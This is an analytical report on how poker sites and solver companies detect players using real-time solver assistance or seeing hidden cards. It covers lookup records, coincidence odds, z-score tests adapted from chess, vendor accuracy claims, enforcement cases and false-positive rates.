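Witnesses can provide evidence that the client's records lack, as the flatmates did in the Kruse case. A witness may have seen the second machine or read messages in which the player talks about it. After that case, GGNetwork added an icon to its hand replayer so that players could report suspicious hands, but an opponent who uses it usually has only the betting as evidence.

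Another of Ruscitti's accusers, Mario Arribas, says in Card Player's *World Series of Poker Michigan Player Suspended After RTA Use Alleged* (2024) that Ruscitti casually admitted to a friend of his that he checked situations on GTO Wizard while playing. This would be important if true, but it is a second-hand claim from a rival, and Ruscitti says he doesn't use GTO Wizard at all. Saved messages, a photograph that identifies the player, or separate accounts from several witnesses would be much stronger evidence.

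### The solver company's records

A company that computes solutions on its own servers can record each request, whichever device it came from. GTO Wizard gives the public limited access to this kind of evidence through Fair Play Check. In March 2025, *GGPoker Partners with GTO Wizard to Crack Down on Poker Cheaters* described it as a new tool that shows whether someone had solved a specific board on GTO Wizard within a set period. The players in Michigan were already using it against Ruscitti in October 2024.

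Suppose a player makes a surprising bet at 9:14 p.m., and solver records show that someone solved the same five cards at 9:13. The poker site could not have learned this from the computer the player was using to play. If the cards had instead been looked up at 11 p.m., after the session, that would be ordinary study.

PokerNews's 2024 article on the tool refers to solver outputs that someone "looked up", while its 2025 article refers to boards that someone "solved". The difference matters because, if the tool lists only new calculations, it could miss a player who opens a stored solution, which is what Kruse's flatmates described. Both articles describe a check on the situation, and a match alone doesn't establish which customer was responsible.

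Poker operators can learn more by cooperating privately with solver companies. GGPoker closed 31 accounts in March 2025 after consulting GTO Wizard, Card Player reported. ACR Poker also cross-checks hands from its tables with GTO Wizard, and said in October 2026 that it hoped to extend the analysis to every final table. In principle, the companies could also compare internet connections or payment names to check whether a solver customer and a poker player were the same person. That comparison would be weaker if the player used a borrowed login or a different internet connection.

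### Could a match be a coincidence?

The number of cards that match makes a large difference. The flop, which is the first three shared cards, can be any of 22,100 combinations. A complete board of five cards can be any of 2,598,960. Suppose GTO Wizard's customers looked up 10,000 boards during the period of the check, each as random as a fresh deal. (The 10,000 is an assumption for the sake of the calculation.)

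Each lookup has a 1 in 22,100 chance of matching a particular flop. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 lookups matches is 1 − (22,099/22,100)^10,000, or about 36%, even if the player under suspicion has never opened a solver. For a complete board, the same calculation gives about 0.4%, or one in 260. A matching board is therefore much stronger evidence than a matching flop, which could easily be luck.

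No suit outranks another in poker, so the ace of spades, king of hearts and seven of clubs pose the same strategic problem as the ace of hearts, king of diamonds and seven of spades. There are 24 ways to relabel the four suits. If a check treats all of these versions as one board, many more lookups will match, so coincidences will be more common.

Accounting for the order of the cards, by contrast, increases the count. The figure of 2,598,960 ignores which cards came on the flop and which came fourth and fifth, but this order affects strategy because players bet between the stages. Each set of five cards can arrive in 20 ways that matter, for a total of 51,979,200.

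| What has to match | Distinct possibilities | Chance of at least one match in 10,000 random lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Flop, exact suits | 22,100 | 36% |
| Flop, suits interchangeable | about 920 | over 99.9% |
| Five cards in any order, exact suits | 2,598,960 | 0.4% |
| Five cards in any order, suits interchangeable | about 108,000 | 9% |
| Flop, fourth and fifth card in order, exact suits | 51,979,200 | 0.02% |
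| Flop, fourth and fifth card in order, suits interchangeable | about 2,170,000 | 0.5% |

The rows with interchangeable suits are based on the assumption that all 24 versions are different, which is true of most complete boards and of any flop with three ranks and three suits. On those assumptions, a flop match is no use as evidence if the check treats suits as interchangeable. A full-board match is still useful, but the chance of a coincidence ranges from one in 11 to about one in 5,200, depending on how the check treats suits and order.

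Customers also study some boards far more than others, perhaps because a course or video uses them as examples. If customers look up a particular five-card board 20 times as often as the average board, the chance of a coincidence rises from 0.4% to about 7%.

An accidental match is much less likely over a shorter period. If the 10,000 lookups were spread evenly over an hour, about 167 would fall in any one minute, and the chance of an accidental match with an exact flop in that minute would be less than 1%. Investigators therefore need to know when each lookup happened and whether it came before the player acted.

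They also need to know how many hands the accuser checked. Someone who tests 200 of a rival's complete boards, each with a one in 260 chance of an accidental match, has a 54% chance of finding at least one. Showing only that screenshot would make an unremarkable result look incriminating. But the chance of a dozen matches among the 200 would be less than one in a billion if the lookups were random and independent.

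The professional player Matt Berkey made a similar point about the Ruscitti screenshots. He said that two of the three screenshots Arribas posted had "zero application" to the hands in question, and that substantial evidence would mean something like dozens of checks that did correspond. Hiller said that Ruscitti "would often fail" the check after a long pause. Readers can't tell how far this exceeded chance without knowing how many hands Hiller tested.

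A match can be innocent without being a random coincidence. Everyone at the table sees the same board, as does the audience at a streamed final table. An opponent who loses a large pot may look up the hand a minute later. The independence assumption fails in these cases because the same hand prompted both the bet and the lookup.

GTO Wizard's tournament solutions show how different these two problems are. Fair Play Check includes solutions from the new ICM feature and records when customers generated them. To get one, a customer can enter the stack of every player at the table. At a nine-player table, if eight stacks could each take only ten values, there would be 100 million combinations, and the total number of chips in play would determine the ninth stack. Two people would almost never enter the same nine stacks by chance, but any number of spectators could copy them from a broadcast.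 The solver company would have to identify the customer to establish whether it was a player or a spectator.

A check that finds nothing is weak evidence of honesty. Cherish Andrews, who finished second to Ruscitti in the World Series of Poker event, checked hands from it against GTO Wizard's records and found no matches. This fits Ruscitti's denial, but it would also fit the use of another solver. PioSolver, for instance, runs on the customer's own computer, so GTO Wizard has no record of what it calculates. A company that sells assistance for use during play may keep its own records, but it has a commercial reason not to share them with poker sites.

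## Can a player's decisions alone show that a solver was used?

A player who runs a solver at home may leave no record with any solver company, but the poker site still has a record of every bet. GGNetwork said after the Kruse case that its staff start with that record, but it did not explain how they score the hands. The best-documented public method comes from chess. In *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, explains how to test whether someone's moves are too good for a player of their strength. The arithmetic works just as well for poker, but poker lacks some of what Regan's method relies on, above all a reliable measure of each player's skill.

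### Turning decisions into a z-score

An investigator begins by choosing which decisions to score. Most poker decisions are easy, such as folding a terrible hand before the flop, and a solver doesn't help with them. The useful decisions are ones where the solver rates one action clearly above the others and good players often choose a different one. The investigator has to select them by the situation, without looking at what the player did, because anyone would look guilty if the sample contained only their most brilliant hands.

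Each decision is then scored by agreement or by expected-value loss. An agreement test gives one point if the player's action matches the solver's. This is simpler, but it treats small and large mistakes the same. Expected-value loss reflects the size of each mistake, though a few very large ones can dominate the total.

The investigator also needs a prediction of how an unaided player of the same strength would score. The gap between the actual and predicted scores only means something in relation to the ordinary variation among honest players, so the test divides the gap by the standard deviation of the score. The result is the z-score. For an agreement test, if an honest player has probability *pᵢ* of matching the solver on decision *i*, the formula is:

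*z* = (number of matches − Σ*pᵢ*) / √(Σ*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*))

Suppose an unaided expert is expected to match the solver on 80% of hard decisions. Over 100 decisions, the expected number of matches is 80 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4. A player with 92 matches has a z-score of 3. The calculation for expected-value loss is similar. If the expert gives up an average of 0.10 big blinds per hard decision, with a standard deviation of 0.20, the total loss over 100 decisions should be about 10 big blinds, with a standard deviation of 2. A player who gives up only 4 big blinds is again 3 standard deviations better than predicted.

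Regan converts z-scores into frequencies using the bell curve. An honest player reaches a z-score of 2 by chance about once in 44 tests, a score of 3 once in 741, a score of 4 once in 31,574 and a score of 5 once in 3.5 million. The odds that a player cheated also depend on how many people cheat, so a z-score of 4 doesn't mean those odds are 31,573 to 1.

### Regan's two stages

Regan's method starts with a quick screening that counts how often the player's moves agree with a chess engine (the chess counterpart of a solver) and measures the average loss, in hundredths of a pawn, from the moves that disagree. It combines these into an index on the same scale as the number of heads in 100 coin flips. A player performing exactly as their rating predicts scores 50, and the standard deviation is 5, so most honest results fall between 40 and 60. Regan treats 65 as an amber alert, 70 as orange and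 75 as red. A high score only justifies a closer look. The screening can also reassure officials that a player under suspicion had an ordinary tournament.

The full test describes a player with three numbers, normally derived from the player's rating: sensitivity (strategic judgement), consistency (avoiding tactical disasters) and "heave" (roughly the opposite of deep thinking). The model uses them to assign a probability to each legal move in every position. Regan compares this to a die with 1,000 faces, on which a move with a 35% probability covers 350. Rolling such a die for every position simulates an honest player of the same strength, and the test estimates how often that player would do as well as the real one.

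Regan calibrated the model on in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between players of nearly equal rating. He then tested it on millions of randomised trials with composite players, which he calls "Frankenstein Players", to confirm that honest results follow the bell curve at every rating level. The formula above assumes that decisions are independent, which isn't quite true of moves in the same game, so Regan reduces z-scores by 10–15%.

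He prefers to screen with 100 moves, usually from four games, and says 50 are enough for the bell curve to be a good approximation. That is a small sample by poker standards. A chess player makes dozens of scorable moves in a game, while many poker hands require only an easy fold.

Regan distinguishes between a test's safety, which is how rarely it gives honest players high scores, and its sensitivity, which is how reliably it gives high scores to players who deviate. He gave up some sensitivity to make the results easier to explain and less affected by unusual data. A low score from his test is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than a high score is of abnormal play.

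### What makes poker harder

Mixed strategies complicate the agreement test. Suppose the solver bets 70% of the time with a particular hand and checks 30%. Someone who copies those frequencies perfectly will choose the solver's more frequent action only 70% of the time. An honest player who always bets will choose it every time, and will seem more likely to be using a solver. Counting both actions as correct avoids this mistake, but then almost everyone passes, and the investigator can't use the decision to identify solver users.

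Expected-value loss handles the problem better, because both actions have a loss of zero. The investigator can concentrate on decisions where the wrong choice loses expected value. The frequencies are still useful evidence, but only over many similar decisions. If unaided experts bet 80% of the time in some type of situation and solvers bet 70%, it takes about 256 such decisions to separate the two at a z-score of 4. The exact same situation rarely comes up twice, so the investigator would have to group similar ones and hope that the solver's frequencies are similar across each group.

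A good poker player also departs from equilibrium on purpose. In the earlier river example, the best response to an opponent who folds too often is to bluff with every losing hand, but the solver, which assumes a competent opponent, might bluff with only a third of them. Folding a strong hand saves money against someone who never bluffs, though the solver may score it as a serious error. An honest expert's agreement rate can therefore be low in a soft game and rise at a tougher table. In chess, a player has much less to gain from a move that the engine rates as bad.

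Strong players have also memorised a lot of solver output. Regan removes familiar opening moves from the sample because playing them shows preparation rather than skill at the board. A poker investigator could leave out decisions before the flop for the same reason. Removing everything else that players learn from solvers would be much harder, because they pick up general habits, such as betting small on certain kinds of flop, and apply them to cards they have never studied. Honest experts probably agree with solvers more often now that these tools have spread, so a model trained on old hands would wrongly flag some of that improvement as cheating.

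Good training data are also harder to find for poker than for chess. Regan could use in-person chess games, where he thinks cheating is rare and where the complete record of moves is often public. Most live poker hands leave no record of the cards that players folded. Online records are complete, but some of the players in them used solvers, and including those players would make the "unaided" standard too high.

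### Why results are a poor substitute

A chess rating summarises many games against opponents of known strength, and luck has little effect on it. In the GeoComply interview, Andress says that if one of two grandmasters uses an engine, that player always beats the other. In poker, though, a player with perfect advice can lose for weeks because the other players keep getting better cards.

A win-rate alert, which flags accounts that win faster than seems plausible, needs either a huge sample or a huge advantage. If results in no-limit hold'em have a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per 100 hands, a reasonable round figure, then an account that wins *d* more big blinds per 100 hands than expected needs 100 × (400/*d*)² hands to reach a z-score of 4.

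An alert of this kind would need 640,000 hands to detect an extra 5 big blinds per 100 hands, which is roughly a strong professional's whole win rate. It would need only 6,400 hands to detect an extra 50. It could therefore catch a player with an enormous advantage fairly quickly, but would take a very long time to detect a modest improvement from a solver.

The same noise makes it hard to give poker players anything like a chess rating. After 100,000 hands, the standard error of a player's win rate is still about 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, so a break-even player can be hard to tell from a good professional. The player's opponents may also have changed over that many hands. A site can get a steadier estimate by scoring decisions instead of results. But if it estimates a suspect's unaided strength from the suspect's own decisions, any solver help with those decisions raises the estimate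 too.

### Help on only some decisions

Selective assistance means taking help on only a fraction of decisions. Its effect on the sample size is easiest to see in an example, in which all the figures are illustrative. An unaided expert agrees with the solver on 80% of hard decisions. The same player following a solver agrees on 95%. (It isn't 100% because people make copying errors, and because the player's solver and the site's may use different assumptions.)

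If the player takes help on a fraction *f* of hard decisions, the expected agreement rate is 0.80 + 0.15*f*. Over *n* decisions, the player averages 0.15*fn* more matches than an unaided player. The standard deviation of an unaided player's matches is 0.4√*n*, so the average z-score is 0.375*f*√*n*. This reaches 4 when *n* is about 114/*f*².

| Share of hard decisions with help | Expected agreement | Hard decisions needed for an average z-score of 4 | Hands needed, if one in 20 contains a hard decision |
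|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 114 | 2,300 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 455 | 9,100 |
| 20% | 83% | 2,840 | 57,000 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 11,400 | 228,000 |
| 2% | 80.3% | 284,000 | 5.7 million |

Detecting half as much help takes a sample four times as large, because the player's extra matches with the solver shrink in proportion to the amount of help, *f*, while the random variation hardly changes.

These figures are also somewhat optimistic. With an average z-score of 4, about half of such players would fall below the threshold. To catch 95% of them, the site would need about 170 decisions for a player who always takes help and about 22,300 for one who takes it a tenth of the time. Applying Regan's 10–15% reduction for dependence would raise the basic figure of 114 to between 140 and 160.

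A single tournament final table is far too short to show solver use. If it lasts 200 hands and one in 20 contains a hard decision, the investigator has 10 hard decisions to examine. Even a player who followed a solver on all 10 would have an average z-score of only about 1.2.

The number of decisions needed depends on which decisions are examined. If unaided experts agreed with the solver 60% of the time instead of 80%, and assisted players still agreed 95% of the time, about 31 decisions would be enough to detect someone who always took help. If the decisions were so easy that the rates were 98% and 99.5%, it would take about 1,390. A site that includes every routine fold in its analysis therefore makes solver use harder to detect.

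A careful cheat can also choose which decisions to use a solver for. Suppose a tenth of the pots are ten times as large as the rest, and mistakes cost money in proportion to the pot. A player who used the solver only in the large pots would get about 53% of the financial benefit of using it all the time, but detecting this with the overall agreement test would take 100 times as many decisions.

The site can respond by testing large pots separately. The player takes help every time in those pots, so 114 hard decisions are again enough, and the site should find them among about 1,140 hard decisions in pots of all sizes. But the site has to guess when the player takes help, which might instead be only on the river, only against one opponent or only late at night. If the site tests an honest player for 20 such patterns, the chance of at least one z-score of 4 or more rises from one in 31,574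 to as much as about one in 1,600.

### The honest player who is slightly better

The calculation so far assumes the site knows the player's unaided agreement rate is exactly 80%, but in practice the site has to estimate it. A player who takes help on 20% of hard decisions agrees with the solver 83% of the time, and so does an honest player who is slightly better. With a large enough sample, the site can be almost certain that both players are above 80%, but more decisions will not show which of them used a solver.

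The formula can include this uncertainty. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the site's error in estimating an honest player's agreement rate. The average z-score becomes:

*z* = 0.15*f* / √(0.16/*n* + *τ*²)

As the sample grows, 0.16/*n* shrinks towards zero but *τ* stays the same, so the z-score can never exceed 0.15*f*/*τ* on average. If *τ* is two percentage points, a player who takes help on 20% of hard decisions will never average more than 1.5, however long they play. To average 4 or above, a player would have to take help on more than about 53% of these decisions.

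An error of two points is modest. Regan trained his chess model on a decade of games with reliable ratings, and he estimates that its predictions still have a relative error of about 4% at most rating levels. If a poker model's expected agreement rate were off by the same proportion, a predicted rate of 80% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from about 77% to 83%.

A site might look for differences in where the two players do well. Suppose unaided experts get half of the hard decisions right 90% of the time and the other half right 70% of the time. Solver help on a random 20% of each half would raise these rates to 91% and 75%, because the solver adds more where people are weaker. An honest improver might instead reach 93% and 73%. But study also tends to help most where a player is weak, so an honest improver could easily reach 91% and 75% as well. To tell the two apart, the site would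 need a very accurate model of how people improve, not just of how well they play now.

Another option is to compare players with their own past, which avoids guessing how they rank against everyone else. A sudden improvement is worth investigating, but distinguishing 80% from 83% at a z-score of 4 takes about 5,700 hard decisions in each period. A player can also improve honestly in that time, and someone who used a solver from the first day would show no change.

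Comparing online play with supervised play would be more convincing, because study should help in both. But live poker is slow. At 30 hands an hour, with one hard decision every 20 hands, a player would need 3,800 hours at the table to face 5,700 hard decisions.

### Adding other evidence

Evidence other than the decisions themselves can separate two players whose decisions look the same. Regan combines a z-score for the quality of a player's moves with one for their behaviour on the site, such as clicks, changes of window and the timing of moves. If the two scores are independent and given equal weight, the combined score is their sum divided by √2. Two scores of 3.5 become 4.95, which an honest player would reach about once in 2.7 million tests.

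The independence assumption needs checking in poker because honest players also pause over hard decisions. Regan addresses this by comparing a player's behaviour with their usual tendencies.

Physical evidence can make a moderate z-score much more convincing. Regan often gets results between 3 and 4, and argues that even 2.5 becomes strong evidence if officials find a phone on the player. He mentions one case with a z-score of 3.29 in which the player wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather, something he estimates perhaps ten players a year do. A sharper version of the model later gave some scores above 5, and newly discovered games raised the overall result above 6.

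Regan contrasts the sweater with a pair of green sneakers, which might be even rarer but have nothing to do with cheating. An investigator who looks for anything odd about a suspect will nearly always find something. In poker, a record that the player's solver account was used to look up the board just before a surprising bet would be relevant, like the phone. Opponents' vague feeling that the player acts strangely is closer to the green sneakers.

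### Why seeing hidden cards is easier to detect

Poker players call someone who can secretly see opponents' private cards a superuser. Sofen (2026), in *Is a New Superuser Targeting High-Stakes Online Poker Players?*, notes that no superuser scandal had matched the scale of the 2000s scandal known by the screen name POTRIPPER. The remote-access attacks reported in September 2026 revived fears of superusers. A superuser's decisions depend on information that no honest player has, however talented, which makes the statistical test much stronger.

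In the river example, an honest caller who calls half the time, as the equilibrium requires, has a 50% chance of being right about each bet, with or without a solver, while a superuser can be right every time. An honest caller has a one in 32,768 chance of getting 15 such decisions right, which is about as rare as a z-score of 4. The full-time solver user in the earlier example needed 114 hard decisions to stand out as much.

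Some honest callers call more often than others, so a better test compares how often a person calls bluffs with how often the same person calls bets made with winning hands. For an honest caller in this model, the two rates are equal on average, however often that person calls. A superuser who looked at the opponent's cards on a tenth of these decisions would create a gap of ten percentage points, and the test would reach an average z-score of 4 after about 1,800 bets. Reaching that score took 11,400 bets for a solver user who got help equally rarely.

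The smaller sample is useful, but the greater advantage is that better strategy doesn't create a gap between how often a player calls bluffs and how often they call winning hands. In this model, an honest player who has studied for years and agrees with the solver on every decision can still call both at the same rate. The test is therefore much less likely to mistake a slightly better honest player for a cheat.

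In real poker, a player's own cards affect what the opponent can hold, because two players can't both have the ace of spades. Some bettors also reveal the strength of their hands through their timing or bet size. A site can calculate the effect of the cards and allow some margin for players who read opponents well. Superusers can hide by deliberately calling some bets they know they will lose, but each of these calls reduces their profit.

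The poker site has the best data for this test because it knows everyone's cards, including those in hands that ended with a fold. Players who suspect an opponent can run a smaller version of it on their own hand histories, since they know which of their own bets were bluffs. Hands between other people are less reliable evidence because players usually see those cards only if someone called, so the sample leaves out most of the folds.

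WPN reviewed more than two million hands for this kind of advantage, and one of the checks GGPoker announced in October 2026 also looks for it. The speed of correct decisions may add to the evidence. In PokerNews' *Are You as Fast as a Superuser?*, readers try to match "Player A", a superuser who makes the correct river decisions in under two seconds, which is less time than someone would normally need to consult a solver.

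Other players may notice a superuser before statistical tests detect one. Richards cites a report by the Spanish outlet *Poker Red* that two sites had received warnings about the Paul Gregg account, and that the site that banned the account refunded the cheated players. The report does not establish whether the site acted on a statistical test or a complaint.

### Detection in practice

One of the few independent accounts of a poker site's detection work is old and concerns bots. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) describes seven machine-learning projects at companies. In one, called Project BOT, a poker site wanted to identify accounts that played automatically and lock them quickly. Two or three consultants worked with one or two of the company's experts. Their data included the actions players took in each situation, along with internet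 addresses, device details, clicks and timing.

The site cancelled the project before it was finished, despite promising results, because nobody could predict how well the final product would work. Arpteg and colleagues give no error rates, but they explain that developers can't know how a learning system will perform until they have tested it on data. We can infer little from the cancellation about what is possible in 2026, or about detecting solver users, who, unlike bots, click the buttons themselves.

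More recent figures come from companies that sell detection. SBC News' *EvenBet Gaming reinforces hunt for AI threats in poker games* (2024) quotes the poker software supplier EvenBet as saying that its system could identify potential bots "with up to 99% precision". Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, so it doesn't measure how many bots the system missed, and "up to" makes the figure a best case. EvenBet's system also used device identification and other fraud checks, so the figure doesn't measure what betting decisions alone can show.

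AceGuardian, a company that monitors play for several sites, including WPT Global, makes the stronger claim that it can detect five kinds of cheating, including real-time assistance, from gameplay alone. It says it monitors about 30% of the online poker market. *The independent AI infrastructure underneath modern poker* (2026), a press deck from AceGuardian and QuintAce, which share a founder, puts AceGuardian's coverage at more than 90% of known bots, with more than 99% precision.

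Both percentages are about bots, and the deck gives no separate figure for real-time assistance. The 90% covers only known bots, so it leaves out any that nobody has identified. The deck also doesn't explain how the company established which flagged accounts were really bots, so a reader can't tell whether the 99% is based on confessions and physical evidence or on the company's agreement with its own earlier judgements.

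PokerNews' *New Open-Source Superuser Detection Software Released to the Public* (2026) reports that in October 2026, after the remote-access attacks, AceGuardian also released open-source code for finding superusers by analysing their hands. Publishing the code is better than quoting a percentage in a press deck, because outsiders can run it on hands where they already know who could see the cards. They could also run it on the hands of honest experts and count the false alarms.

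A similar trial for solver use would be straightforward to design. Researchers could ask strong players to play thousands of hands in a supervised room, give some of them a solver on a random share of decisions, and have the detector's developers guess who had help without seeing the assignments. The unassisted group would have to include players who study heavily with solvers, since a detector is most likely to flag them by mistake. No poker operator or detection company appears to have published results from such a trial, so the error rate for detecting solver advice from play alone is unknown.

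## How do sites punish players, and how often might they be wrong?

A site that suspects a player of using a solver usually has to act without direct proof, such as a confession or a photograph of a second computer. The penalties can be heavy, and no poker operator appears to have published how often it punishes innocent players.

### Penalties and who decides

The mildest penalty is a warning, which lets the player keep playing. GGPoker's most severe is a permanent ban and confiscation of the money in the account. In September 2020 the site said it would impose both on anyone it caught using RTA from then on, according to *GGPoker Responds to Cheating Scandal With Bans and Warnings*. By 2025, *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters* described them only as possible consequences.

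A temporary suspension may be part of an investigation rather than a punishment. WSOP Online suspended Kevin Ruscitti's account after the Michigan players accused him in October 2024. *WSOP Online Addresses RTA Concerns* reports that the site asked players not to "rush to judgment" without information they might not have. Ruscitti expected to get the account back once he sent in identity documents.

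Sites may return confiscated money to the cheat's opponents, but it is hard to work out who should get what. A site knows how much each opponent lost to an account, but not how much of that they would have lost to the same player without a solver. Tournaments are harder still, because everyone who finished below the cheat might have finished higher. The British Gambling Commission's guidance in *Remote gambling and software technical standards* asks operators only to explain the main aims of their policy on recovered funds.

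Refunds also depend on what each site concludes about the same suspect. Richards reported that the site that banned the Paul Gregg account refunded players. Conneller (2026) reports in *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* that Americas Cardroom refused refunds based on its own review, whose conclusion some players dispute. A site that can't recover the money from the cheat would have to pay any refunds itself, which gives it a financial reason to demand strong proof.

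Companies have to cooperate to keep a cheat out of live tournaments. In 2022 GGPoker announced a Poker Integrity Council to review allegations of cheating. Its cases could end in a warning, a suspension, a ban from GGPoker with or without confiscation, or a place on an "industry blacklist". Card Player's *GGPoker, Poker Tours Team Up To Create ‘Industry Blacklist’ For Cheaters* lists 16 brands that had apparently agreed to enforce the blacklist, including the WSOP, the World Poker Tour and the PokerGO Tour, a series of high-stakes live tournaments.

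The council's first five voting members were all professional players: Jason Koon, Andrew Lichtenberger, Fedor Holz, Seth Davies and Nick Petrangelo. Professionals are well placed to judge whether a strange play looks natural, but they may have won or lost money against the person they are judging. GGPoker also sponsored Koon. Card Player called the council "quasi-independent" and could not establish how GGPoker had chosen its members. GGPoker invited other players to apply, saying it wanted to keep the council neutral.

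Card Player's account of the announcement mentions no right of appeal. The British standard on cheating also has no procedure for players who say a site closed their account by mistake. They would have to rely on the site's general complaints process, other consumer rules or the courts. A Card Player column about GGPoker's powers suggests that players unhappy with a site's enforcement can only "vote with their feet". A shared blacklist weakens even that remedy, at least for live poker.

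### GGPoker's 2020 bans

GGPoker's announcement after the Kruse case is still one of the most detailed counts of RTA penalties from any operator. The site banned 40 accounts and issued 40 warnings. It confiscated $1,175,305 from 13 of the banned accounts, an average of about $90,000 each. The other 27 may have been nearly empty, or GGPoker may have treated their offences as less serious. *GGPoker bans 40 accounts for using Real Time Assistance* (2020) reports that GGPoker would return the money to players, and Card Player later wrote that it had.

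GGPoker named nobody and published no evidence about individual accounts, so outsiders know from the announcement how many people it punished but can't check how many of them had used a solver. It is also unclear what a warning meant. Staff might have sent one because they were unsure, or because they were sure but the player had only glanced at a chart.

### Imsirovic and Schindler

Some of the secrecy ended in April 2022, when the professional Alex Foxen publicly accused Ali Imsirovic, Card Player's reigning Player of the Year, of using RTA and multi-accounting (playing under more than one account). Foxen also said that GGPoker had banned Imsirovic. Foxen said he was "100%" certain but shared no proof.

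Justin Bonomo, another leading professional, supported Foxen and reported losing more than $1 million in the games concerned. Bonomo had not seen the evidence against the banned players, but had heard that it was "completely irrefutable" and that their offences ranged from looking at charts before the flop to full collusion. Bonomo said only that the worst offender's first name began with "Ja". Others quickly named Jake Schindler, a former Player of the Year.

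Imsirovic said nothing publicly for more than a year. Card Player's *Former Player Of The Year Ali Imsirovic Admits To Cheating* describes a 30-minute video he released in June 2023. In it, he admitted multi-accounting, including for a short period after the original ban became public, and said that GGPoker had seized $320,000. He denied using RTA, ghosting (taking over another person's account during play), or having any involvement with Schindler, whom he called a good friend.

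The video confirms the ban and the confiscation, but not the solver allegation. Imsirovic's denial isn't strong evidence of innocence, because he has an obvious reason to admit only what others can already prove. GGPoker presumably knows which offences it punished him for. Schindler had not commented when Card Player reported the accusations, and the public case against him consists of other players' statements.

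The PokerGO Tour banned Schindler and Imsirovic in 2022, according to Card Player's *New World Series Of Poker Ownership Could Ban Online Cheats*, but the WSOP let them play. Schindler won a $50,000 WSOP event that year and came third in another in 2023, and Imsirovic twice finished in the money in 2024. Both organisations were among the brands named as enforcing the council's blacklist, so either the council had not listed the two players or the WSOP was not applying the list. In early 2025, a poker room in Houston removed Imsirovic from a $1,500 tournament, refunded his entry and banned him.

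### The 31 accounts closed in 2025

*GGPoker Partners with GTO Wizard to Crack Down on Poker Cheaters* reports that GGPoker closed 31 accounts in March 2025 after working with GTO Wizard to identify players who had used the solver suspiciously during live play. Records of what a player looked up in the solver are potentially much better evidence than a statistical resemblance between the player's decisions and the solver's. GGPoker again did not name the players, and the press reports give no figure for confiscated money.

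Patrick Leonard asked publicly whether the same players would be barred from the WSOP, which GGPoker's owner had bought. Holz, by then GGPoker's integrity ambassador, replied, "That's the plan, and that's what will happen." GGPoker did not confirm this, and WSOP officials declined to comment.

### The review of Barbero's hands

In January 2025, Nacho Barbero, a professional sponsored by ACR Poker, posted an Instagram photo showing GTO Wizard open between his poker tables. He denied using it for his own play. Emils writes in *What Happened In Barbero's RTA Saga?* that Barbero said he was running hands for players he backed financially, who had no solver, and that he offered to let GTO Wizard's team review every hand he had played.

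ACR first dismissed the matter, calling Barbero a "goofball" and "not a GTO-style player". After heavy criticism, it reviewed all his hands from the tournaments in question and concluded that he had not used RTA for his own decisions or anyone else's. *Internal Investigation Finds No RTA Use from ACR Poker Pro Nacho Barbero* (Richards, 2025) also describes a separate review of 1,371 hands, including hundreds of close decisions, by Barbero's friend Leonard. He found that Barbero had nearly always chosen a different bet size or different hands from GTO Wizard's. Barbero made many errors in pots with a re-raise before the flop, where Leonard thought RTA was most common. According to Emils, Barbero departed from the solver in 40% of hands.

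The review is good evidence that Barbero didn't follow a solver throughout the session, but much weaker evidence against occasional use. Under the illustrative agreement rates used earlier (80% unaided, 95% assisted), a player who took help on all of 300 hard decisions would average a z-score of about 6.5, while one who took help on a tenth of them would average about 0.65, well within ordinary luck. Leonard found no sign that Barbero had looked up the hands on his own GTO Wizard account, but conceded that Barbero could have used someone else's.

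Even if Barbero's explanation is true, he committed a smaller offence by having a solver open while he was playing, which Emils says violates any poker site's terms. ACR nevertheless found no wrongdoing. It reached the same conclusion about another ambassador, Ebony Kenney, after a screenshot showed GTO Wizard on her screen during a hand in a January 2024 tournament. She said she had used it only to review situations when she wasn't involved in a hand. ACR may have been right in both cases, but it was judging people it paid to promote the site, and some players asked for an independent review of Barbero's hands.

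### Enforcement in 2026

The enforcement figures published in 2026 mostly concern cheating other than solver use. According to *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (Mullan, 2026), QQPK, a site that mainly serves Asian markets, permanently banned 724 accounts for automated play and other serious violations and promised $300,000 in remediation. The Gregg case involved hidden cards, not solvers. No operator appears to have published a count of the players it punished for solver use in 2026.

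### How many of the flagged players are innocent?

None of these figures shows how many punished players were innocent. That depends partly on the base rate, the share of tested players who break the rule. Suppose a site tests 100,000 players, of whom 500 use a solver. The test catches 60% of the solver users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 300 solver users, misses the other 200, and flags about 100 innocent players (0.1% of 99,500). About a quarter of the flagged players are therefore innocent, even though the test wrongly flags only one honest player in 1,000.

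In general, the odds that a flagged player is guilty are:

(base rate × share of guilty players caught) / ((1 − base rate) × share of innocent players flagged)

In this example, that is (0.005 × 0.6) / (0.995 × 0.001), or about 3 to 1. The same test gives very different odds when solver use is rarer or more common.

| Solver users among 100,000 players | Guilty players flagged | Innocent players flagged | Share of flagged players who are innocent |
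|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 100 | 89% |
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 62% |
| 500 | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 98 | 8% |

The top and bottom rows match Regan's estimates for chess that about one in 5,000 players cheats in person and about 2% of adults cheat online. Nobody has a reliable figure for solver use in poker. The rate may vary between games, since players can win far more by using a solver at high stakes, so a site can't assume that the same score implies the same chance of cheating at every table.

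A second piece of evidence can greatly change the odds. Suppose staff check solver records for all 400 flagged players and find suspicious lookups for half of the guilty ones and 1% of the innocent ones. That leaves 150 guilty players and one innocent player. This calculation works only if the two checks' mistakes are independent. But an honest player who studies constantly is more likely both to play like a solver and to have looked up similar hands. Unless the lookups came before the player acted, the second check would partly repeat the first one's mistakes.

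### What a z-score of 4 assumes

A stricter threshold flags fewer honest players. An honest player exceeds a z-score of 4 by chance about once in 31,574 tests. Among 99,500 honest players, that is about three false flags instead of 100.

The stricter threshold also catches fewer cheats. A threshold of about 3.1 wrongly flags 0.1% of honest players. If solver users' scores vary as much as honest players' scores do, a test that catches 60% of solver users at 3.1 would catch only about 26% at 4, or 128 of the 500. About one in 42 players flagged at 4 would be innocent.

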